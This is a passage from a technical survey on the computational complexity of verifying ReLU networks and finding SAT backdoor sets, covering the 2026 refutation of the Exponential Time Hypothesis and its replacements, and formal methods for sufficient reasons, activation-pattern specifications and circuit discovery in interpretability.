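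A base class could also consist of networks with few linear regions, however many inputs or layers they have. Enumerating the regions would be fast as long as the early layers did not create many more regions than the full network has. Froese and colleagues doubt that any natural condition on a network's structure ensures this, and they do not know whether networks trained on real data would satisfy such a condition. They suggest building easy verification into the training or the architecture instead, for example by using convex networks.

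## The assumptions behind the hardness results

All the hardness results in the earlier sections are conditional. Each proves that a fast algorithm for some problem would contradict an assumption that most researchers believed at the time. In October 2026 one of these assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false. The table sorts the main results by the assumption they were derived from.

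| Assumption | Hardness results |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Exact verification of ReLU networks, even with four neurons per layer; checking whether a network is monotone |
| Some problem in NP has no fast randomised algorithm | Verification after random noise on the weights |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Smallest strong backdoor sets to treewidth 2 or more, and to Horn with a contradiction check; verification with few inputs and one hidden layer |
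| FPT ≠ W[2] | Weak backdoor sets to Horn; strong backdoor sets to renamable Horn; verification with few inputs and two hidden layers |
| FPT ≠ W[P] | Backdoor sets for unit propagation |
| ETH | The claim that region enumeration is close to optimal |

Only the last row has lost its support.

### The refutation of the ETH

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the ETH in 1999. It is the assumption that, for some constant $c > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with two independent algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

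$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, but only slightly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about $1.05n$ for a thousand variables, which is worse than trying every assignment, and about $0.97n$ for a million. It falls to $n/2$ only at $2^{256}$ variables, or about $10^{77}$.

The real constants are much larger. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier algorithms for general 3-SAT only above $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables. The paper's improvements lower this threshold to $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment if there are fewer than $2^{1.09 \times 10^{10}}$ variables.

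The form of the running time explains why the gain grows so slowly. Anthropic's algorithm turns a formula into $K$ tables, each pair of which shares a string of bits, and sums products of table entries over all values of those bits. To compute the sum, it merges groups of tables and then applies the same method to the merged tables. Each extra level of merging squares the number of tables and divides the exponent per shared bit by $\sqrt 2$. Squaring $K$ doubles $\log K$, so the exponent shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. Majdoddin also calculates that no algorithm in a broad class built this way can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. The refutation therefore does not speed up any solver or verifier in use.

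### Why W-hardness survives

In *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, Bottesch (2018) arranges the assumptions in a chain, where each implies the next:

$$\text{ETH} \Rightarrow \text{FPT} \ne \text{W}[1] \Rightarrow \cdots \Rightarrow \text{FPT} \ne \text{W}[\text{P}] \Rightarrow \text{P} \ne \text{NP}.$$

The ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, but they could still differ even if the ETH is false. Detection for unit propagation is W[P]-complete, and the conclusion that it is intractable is especially safe because it needs only the weakest of the assumptions about the W-hierarchy.

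Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* discusses a class between FPT and W[1], called M[1], that lets us say more exactly how far the refutation reaches. Its standard problem is 3-SAT with at most $k \log_2 N$ variables, where $N$ is the length of the input, including any blank symbols added as padding. Trying every assignment takes about $N^k$ steps.

A subexponential algorithm does much better. Let $v$ be the number of variables. Once $v$ passes some threshold that depends on $k$, the algorithm's exponent is at most $v/k$. Since $v \le k \log_2 N$, this is at most $\log_2 N$, so the exponential factor is at most $N$. Below the threshold, the exponential factor depends only on $k$. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable, and M[1] equals FPT. (The threshold has to be computable from $k$, which it is for the new algorithms.)

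The same approach does not work for Clique, the standard problem for W[1]. We can describe a choice of $k$ nodes from a graph with $n$ nodes in about $k \log_2 n$ bits, and write a clause to forbid each pair of nodes that are not adjacent. This uses few enough variables, but the clauses are too long. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, there are 100 variables, and each clause that forbids a pair has 20 literals. If half the pairs of nodes are not adjacent, there are about 22 million such clauses. Splitting them into clauses of three literals adds 17 variables per clause, or about 380 million in total. An algorithm that is barely subexponential in 380 million variables does not help with a problem that has only $10^{30}$ combinations to try.

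The new algorithms work for any fixed clause length, but here the length grows with $\log n$. FPT ≠ W[1] still rules out subexponential algorithms for SAT with no limit on clause length. If an algorithm could solve this problem in $2^{o(v)}$ times polynomial time, the calculation for M[1] would apply to Clique and FPT would equal W[1]. The notation $o(v)$ means any function that grows more slowly than $v$, with a computable threshold as before.

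The set of all variables in a formula is always a backdoor set, so an algorithm that solved SAT in $2^{o(k)}$ times polynomial time, given a backdoor set of $k$ variables, would solve SAT in subexponential time. The factor $2^k$ therefore cannot be made subexponential for formulas with long clauses unless FPT equals W[1]. This argument does not work for formulas with three literals per clause.

### How much evidence W-hardness provides

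FPT ≠ W[1] is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. Bottesch discusses a theorem that describes this gap for W[P], the class at the top of the hierarchy. A certificate of $\log_2 n$ bits never makes a problem hard, because an algorithm can try all $n$ possibilities. According to the theorem, FPT ≠ W[P] exactly when, for every easily computed function $h$ that grows without limit, however slowly, some problem with certificates of $h(n) \log n$ bits is hard. If $h(n) = \log_2 \log_2 n$, an input of a million bits gets a certificate of about 86 bits, whereas P ≠ NP concerns certificates whose length may be any fixed power of $n$.

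Detecting a small backdoor set fits this description, since naming $k$ of $n$ variables takes about $k \log_2 n$ bits. So does the positivity problem, which is to decide whether a network's output is ever positive. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity belongs to W[P] for networks with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs. The certificate identifies a region on which the network is linear by giving $d + 1$ of its corners, each a point where $d$ boundaries meet. The problem is also W[1]-hard.

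W-hardness is weaker evidence than NP-hardness, and the failure of the ETH removes one reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ. W-hardness is still good evidence, because an FPT algorithm for any of these problems would give one for Clique, and the new algorithms don't come close to that.

### Region enumeration and the k × k Clique Hypothesis

For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, region enumeration takes about $n^d$ steps. Froese and colleagues used the ETH to argue that no algorithm can solve positivity in $F(d) \cdot N^{o(d)}$ steps, where $N$ is the size of the network's description and $F$ is any function. This is a stronger claim than W[1]-hardness. FPT ≠ W[1] does not exclude an algorithm that takes $n^{\sqrt d}$ steps, because that algorithm would not be FPT. For 100 neurons and 16 inputs, such an algorithm would take $10^8$ steps, while region enumeration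 would take about $10^{32}$.

Molter describes a replacement for the ETH that Stefan Szeider proposed on October 30, 2026. It concerns the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes form a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns has a clique with one node from each row. There are $k^k = 2^{k \log_2 k}$ ways to choose the nodes. The k × k Clique Hypothesis is that no algorithm solves this problem in $2^{o(k \log k)}$ steps. Szeider proves that this hypothesis, like the ETH, rules out algorithms for Clique that take $F(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$ steps.

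An example shows how the two problems are connected. A grid of 100 rows and 100 columns can be divided into 10 groups of 10 rows. A new graph has a node for each clique that contains one grid node from every row of a group, so each group has at most $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ nodes. Two nodes are adjacent if they come from different groups and all their grid nodes are adjacent to one another. A clique of 10 nodes in the new graph therefore gives a clique of 100 nodes in the grid. Trying all combinations takes $10^{200}$ steps in either graph. But an algorithm that finds a clique of $k$ nodes in $n^{\sqrt k}$ steps would need only about $10^{66}$ on the new graph, which has at most $10^{21}$ nodes. If the number of groups grows slowly with the size of the grid, then by the same construction any algorithm for Clique that takes $F(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$ steps contradicts the hypothesis.

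The bound also holds for networks. The reduction from the previous section needs a colour for each node, and the groups can serve as colours. It produces a network with one input per group and three neurons for each node and edge, so the number of inputs equals the clique size, and the number of neurons is at most about $1.5n^2$ for a graph with $n$ nodes. Squaring the size only doubles the exponent, so an algorithm that took $N^{o(d)}$ steps on the network would still solve the graph problem in $n^{o(k)}$ steps. If the number of inputs had grown like $k^2$, the argument would have excluded only $N^{o(\sqrt d)}$. Under Szeider's hypothesis, the two published results directly imply that the exponent for positivity must grow in proportion to $d$, as Froese and colleagues claimed.

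The weight this deserves depends on the hypothesis, which is only five weeks old. The main argument for it is that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not seem to help with the grid problem. Encoding the problem as a formula produces either long clauses or too many variables, as it does for Clique. Szeider also considered applying OpenAI's method directly to the grid. According to Molter, this gives a $2^{o(k \log k)}$ algorithm only if the number of pairs of rows with a missing edge between them grows more slowly than $k \sqrt{\log k}$. For $k = 1{,}000$, $k\sqrt{\log_2 k}$ is about 3,200, while the grid has 499,500 pairs of rows. Researchers also found a faster algorithm for Clique in November 2026, but Brunner and colleagues note that it improves only the constant in the exponent on these grids.

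### Two hidden layers

We can get a similar bound for networks with two hidden layers without a new hypothesis. The network that solves the hitting set problem has one input for each of the $k$ elements to be chosen and, in its first hidden layer, three neurons per input for each of the $r$ available elements. Molter reports that, unless FPT equals W[1], no algorithm running in $F(k) \cdot r^{o(k)}$ times polynomial time can choose $k$ of $r$ elements that hit every set. Under the same assumption, no algorithm running in $F(d) \cdot w^{o(d)}$ times polynomial time can solve positivity for these networks, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $w$ is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer.

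FPT ≠ W[1] is enough here because a set can be as large as we like. We can split the same 100 bits, which describe 10 nodes out of 1,000, into 50 pairs. Each pair has four possible values, which gives 200 elements, and a solution picks one value for each pair. To forbid two nodes from appearing together, we use a set of 30 elements, made up of the three other values for each of the 10 pairs that name those nodes. This turns choosing 10 nodes out of 1,000 into choosing 50 elements out of 200.

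Cutting the bits into more pieces increases the number of choices and reduces the number of elements. This speeds up an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of choices. If the number of pieces is a large enough function of $k$ alone, the factor $r^{o(k)}$ falls to about $n$, and Clique becomes fixed-parameter tractable. The argument does not work with one hidden layer, where the reduction checks only pairs of inputs.

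### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, recommend returning to an assumption older than the ETH, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. SH is the assumption that, for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps. The group proves that this is equivalent to the same assumption for 3-SAT with $n$ variables and $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps.

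The refutation of the ETH does not affect the SH, because it divides the exponent by about $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is smaller than any fixed power of $n$. The SH rules out an exponent of $n^{0.99}$ but allows $n/\log n$.

The group also proves a general rule for replacing old lower bounds. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with $s$ variables and clauses into a problem whose parameter $k$ is at most about $s^b$. Under the SH, no algorithm solves that problem in $2^{O(k^{1/b - \varepsilon})}$ times polynomial time. Most lower bounds derived from the ETH therefore still hold under the SH with a slightly smaller exponent.

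Vertex cover is the most important example for backdoor sets, since detecting a strong backdoor set to Horn is the same problem. The ETH implied that no algorithm for vertex cover could reduce the exponential factor to $2^{o(k)}$. That bound is no longer supported, but the SH still rules out $2^{k^{0.99}}$, so the possible gain is small. Any gain from the new 3-SAT algorithms would also begin only at astronomically large $k$.

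The SH is too weak to separate running times whose exponents differ by a logarithmic factor. For the k × k grid, it rules out algorithms that take $2^{k^{0.99}}$ steps but not ones that take $2^{O(k)}$, although the best known algorithms take $2^{O(k \log k)}$. It is also not known to imply that FPT differs from W[1].

For region enumeration, the SH gives a slightly weaker bound than Szeider's hypothesis does. The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ and splits its clauses into $d$ groups. Each group gets a node for every assignment to its variables that satisfies its clauses, and edges join nodes whose assignments agree. The resulting graph, and the network built from it, have size $2^{O(s/d)}$. If $d = s^{0.1}$, an algorithm for positivity that took $N^{d^{0.99}}$ steps would solve 3-SAT in $2^{O(s^{0.999})}$ steps, which would contradict the SH. The argument still works if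 the running time has an extra factor such as $2^{d^5}$, but not if that factor can be an arbitrary function of $d$. An algorithm that took $N^{d/\log d}$ steps would contradict Szeider's hypothesis but not the SH.

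## Neurons and input features that suffice for one prediction

A backdoor set of $k$ variables has to work for every way of fixing them, so using one can take $2^k$ proofs. A weaker goal is to fix a few variables at the values they take on one input and prove that the output then stays the same whatever values the other variables take. This takes a single proof, much as a weak backdoor set needs only one good assignment. But the proof covers only inputs that match the fixed values. A proof that fixes ten yes/no answers on a loan application covers one in 1,024 combinations of those answers.

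The claim about the other variables only has to be true, however long it takes to prove, whereas a backdoor set must leave a problem that is easy to solve. A verifier therefore helps to find these sets, but they don't generally make verification easier.

### Sufficient reasons

Suppose a bank approves a loan when the score

$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$$

is positive. The inputs are 1 or 0 and record whether the applicant owns a home ($x_1$), has a job ($x_2$) and has savings ($x_3$). For an applicant with all three, the home alone settles the matter, because the score is at least 0.5 whatever the other two inputs are. The job and the savings together also settle it, but neither does so alone.

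Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define a sufficient reason as a set of input values that determines the model's output whatever values the other inputs take. Other researchers call it an abductive explanation. For images, letting the other pixels take any value is usually too demanding, so most methods let each one change by at most $\epsilon$. Checking whether a set of fixed pixels is sufficient is then an ordinary local robustness query in which those pixels cannot change.

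The standard way to find a sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, set out as follows:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Take the next feature and ask a verifier whether the prediction still holds if this feature is free too.
3. If it does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

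This takes one verifier call per feature, or 784 calls for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image. At a minute per call, that is about 13 hours for one image.

One pass is enough because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee. If the algorithm could not free a feature early on, it cannot free it later, when fewer others are fixed. So no feature can be removed from the final set, although a different set may be smaller. In the loan example, if the algorithm follows the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, it frees the home first and then has to keep both the job and the savings. In the reverse order, it frees the savings and the job and keeps only the home.

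Testing all the features separately, in parallel, and freeing every one that passes can free too many. In the loan example, each of the three inputs can be freed alone, but freeing all three allows a score of −1.5. VeriX+, which *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes as the leading earlier method, tries to free a whole batch at once and splits the batch if that fails. It gets the same result as the one-by-one method with fewer calls.

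### The smallest sufficient reason

Barceló and his co-authors compare three kinds of model with yes/no inputs. The decision diagrams in the table test each input at most once on any path.

| Model | Checking a given set | Is there a set of at most $k$ inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no hidden layer | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

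With no hidden layer, we can fix the inputs that could lower the score most, such as the home in the example. For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether some small set of inputs guarantees the prediction for all values of the other inputs, which puts it in the same complexity class as detecting planted triggers. Brute force over small sets does not put the problem in XP unless P equals NP, because checking even one set is coNP-complete.

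*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the size of the set, even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof turns a graph into a network with one input per node and one hidden neuron per edge. The neuron for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ computes $\max(0, x_i + x_j - 1)$, so it is on only when both inputs are 1. The network outputs "yes" if at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons are on. The reference input sets every node's input to 1.

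If we fix $k$ inputs at 1, the others may all be 0, and then only the edges between the fixed nodes stay on. There are $k(k-1)/2$ such edges exactly when every two of the $k$ nodes are adjacent, so finding a sufficient reason of size $k$ means finding a clique of size $k$.

This network is monotone, so checking a set takes one evaluation, with every free input at 0. The only hard part is choosing the set, and that would still be hard with a fast verifier.

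### Larger networks

Verifying a smaller network can reduce the time per call. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike and add error bounds, so that any set of features sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. A set that fails on the reduced network may still be sufficient for the original, so their method then enlarges the network step by step and tries to remove more features from the set. The set shrinks as the network grows, and a user can stop at any point with a sufficient set.

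FAME avoids both the separate calls and the choice of order. It computes a linear bound on how far any other label can catch up with the predicted one. Each feature $j$ then has a cost $c_j$, the most that freeing it can take off the lead. If the lead is $m$ at the original input, the method can free any set $A$ of features with

$$\sum_{j \in A} c_j \le m.$$

In the loan example, the lead is 2.5, and freeing $x_1$, the job or the savings can reduce it by at most 2, 1 and 1 respectively. The method can therefore free both the job and the savings, and it finds the one-element set $\{x_1\}$ in one step. With several rival labels, there is one limit on the total reduction per label, and choosing the most features to free within all the limits is a knapsack problem.

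In a real network, the bounds on each feature's effect come from a relaxation and are too high, so FAME frees one group of features, recomputes the bounds on a restricted region and repeats. It then tests the remaining features one at a time. Boumazouza and her co-authors report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The sets are guaranteed to be sufficient, but they are minimal only relative to the relaxation. Exact methods are too slow on this network to determine how much smaller a true minimal set would be.

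### Activation patterns

The same idea works for hidden neurons. A neural activation pattern specifies whether each of some neurons is active or inactive, and leaves the others free. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications (2022)* proposed using such patterns as specifications, which requires proving that every input that produces the pattern gets a certain label. A weaker version covers only inputs that also lie within the usual distance $\epsilon$ of a reference image.

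Unlike a small box around one image, a pattern can cover many different images of one class. A pattern that fixes fewer neurons matches more inputs, so a small set is valuable here because it extends the guarantee to more inputs, not because it leaves fewer cases to check.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues start with every neuron that has the same phase on nearly all of a class's training inputs (95% or 99%, depending on the network). They then run the deletion algorithm on these neurons, with Marabou as the verifier. They tested a tumour classifier with 128 hidden neurons and a digit classifier with 1,024. Coverage in the table is the share of the class's test inputs that match the pattern.

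| Class | Neurons at start | Coverage | Neurons after deletion | Coverage | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, label 0 | 102 | 81% | 31 | 95% | 102 |
| Tumour, label 1 | 93 | 80% | 32 | 94% | 93 |
| Digit 0 | 751 | 72% | 480 | 99% | 751 |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 70% | 491 | 99% | 745 |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 75% | 506 | 97% | 712 |

By comparison, boxes with $\epsilon = 0.2$ around reference images contained none of the digit test images.

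The coverage figures need careful interpretation because Geng and colleagues accepted a pattern as a specification if either version of the claim held. If the proof used the limit $\epsilon$ as well as the pattern, it covers only matching inputs within $\epsilon$ of the reference image. They also kept a neuron whenever Marabou timed out after five minutes, so some patterns may contain unnecessary neurons.

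The digit patterns are also large, fixing the phases of nearly half the network's neurons. The pattern for digit 0 is one of $2^{480}$ possible combinations of phases for its neurons, and the experiment gives no information about the others.

Freeing neurons in random groups instead of one at a time reduced the calls for the digit classifier to between 25 and 33 per class. The resulting patterns had 532 to 562 neurons and covered 93 to 94% of the test images.

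A third method uses counterexamples. If an attack finds an image that the network misclassifies, any valid pattern must fix at least one neuron whose phase on that image differs from the starting pattern. Otherwise the image would match the valid pattern. Finding a smallest pattern is therefore a hitting set problem, with one set of neurons per counterexample. Geng and colleagues take all the neurons on which any counterexample differs, rather than solving this problem exactly, and call the verifier only at the end. For the digits, this needed 15 to 21 calls but left 618 to 699 neurons in the pattern.

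They also ran the attacks on VGG-19, a large image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. The estimated patterns matched about 40% of the training images in their classes and none of the attack images. No verifier can yet handle a network of this size, so these patterns are only conjectures.

### Sufficient circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how networks compute their outputs. They look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce a behaviour by themselves. A sufficient reason fixes the chosen variables and lets the rest vary, whereas with a circuit the chosen neurons compute as usual and the rest are fixed, often at 0.

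Adolfi and colleagues study how hard it is to find a circuit with at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. For a single input, a circuit can be checked by running it once, and the problem is NP-complete. For all inputs it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Both versions are W[1]-hard even if the parameters include the circuit's size and the network's depth, number of inputs and largest weight, so keeping networks shallow or circuits small does not make the search tractable in general. The proof for a single input again reduces from the clique problem, using a network with a neuron for each node and edge of the graph. Under standard assumptions, polynomial-time algorithms also cannot reliably approximate the size of the smallest circuit.

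An easier goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one for a single input, we list the neurons in any order and consider switching them off in that order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so the output must change from right to wrong at some point in the list. Binary search finds such a point in about ten evaluations for 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi et al. suggest that popular circuit-discovery tools mostly find quasi-minimal circuits.

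The deletion algorithm is less reliable for circuits than for sufficient reasons, because putting a neuron back can break a working circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example built around three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The network combines them with "exclusive or", so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the result, so deletion keeps all three, even though removing both copies of $x_1$ together would leave a correct circuit with one component.

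Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter requirement avoids this problem. The circuit's output must stay close to the network's as the input varies over a region and the removed components vary over the values they could take there. If every combination of those values is possible, adding components to a circuit that meets the requirement never makes it fail, and deleting components in a single pass leaves a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without violating the requirement.

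To check a circuit over a whole region, they join a copy of it to the full network, feed both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the outputs differ by at most a set tolerance. The table compares this with the usual practice of testing sampled inputs. Both methods used plain deletion and set removed components to 0. Sizes are in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters for the other datasets. The robust share is the percentage of circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole region.

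| Dataset | Size, sampled | Robust share, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in the region, so agreement on samples is poor evidence that a circuit is faithful throughout it. But the proofs take thousands of times as long as sampling, and the networks tested are small vision networks.

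Hitting sets can also show how far a circuit is from the smallest possible. Under the stricter requirement, a blocking set is a group of components of which every working circuit must include at least one. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest circuit. Using only the blocking sets of up to three components gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some of their runs, the circuit found by deletion matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit works.
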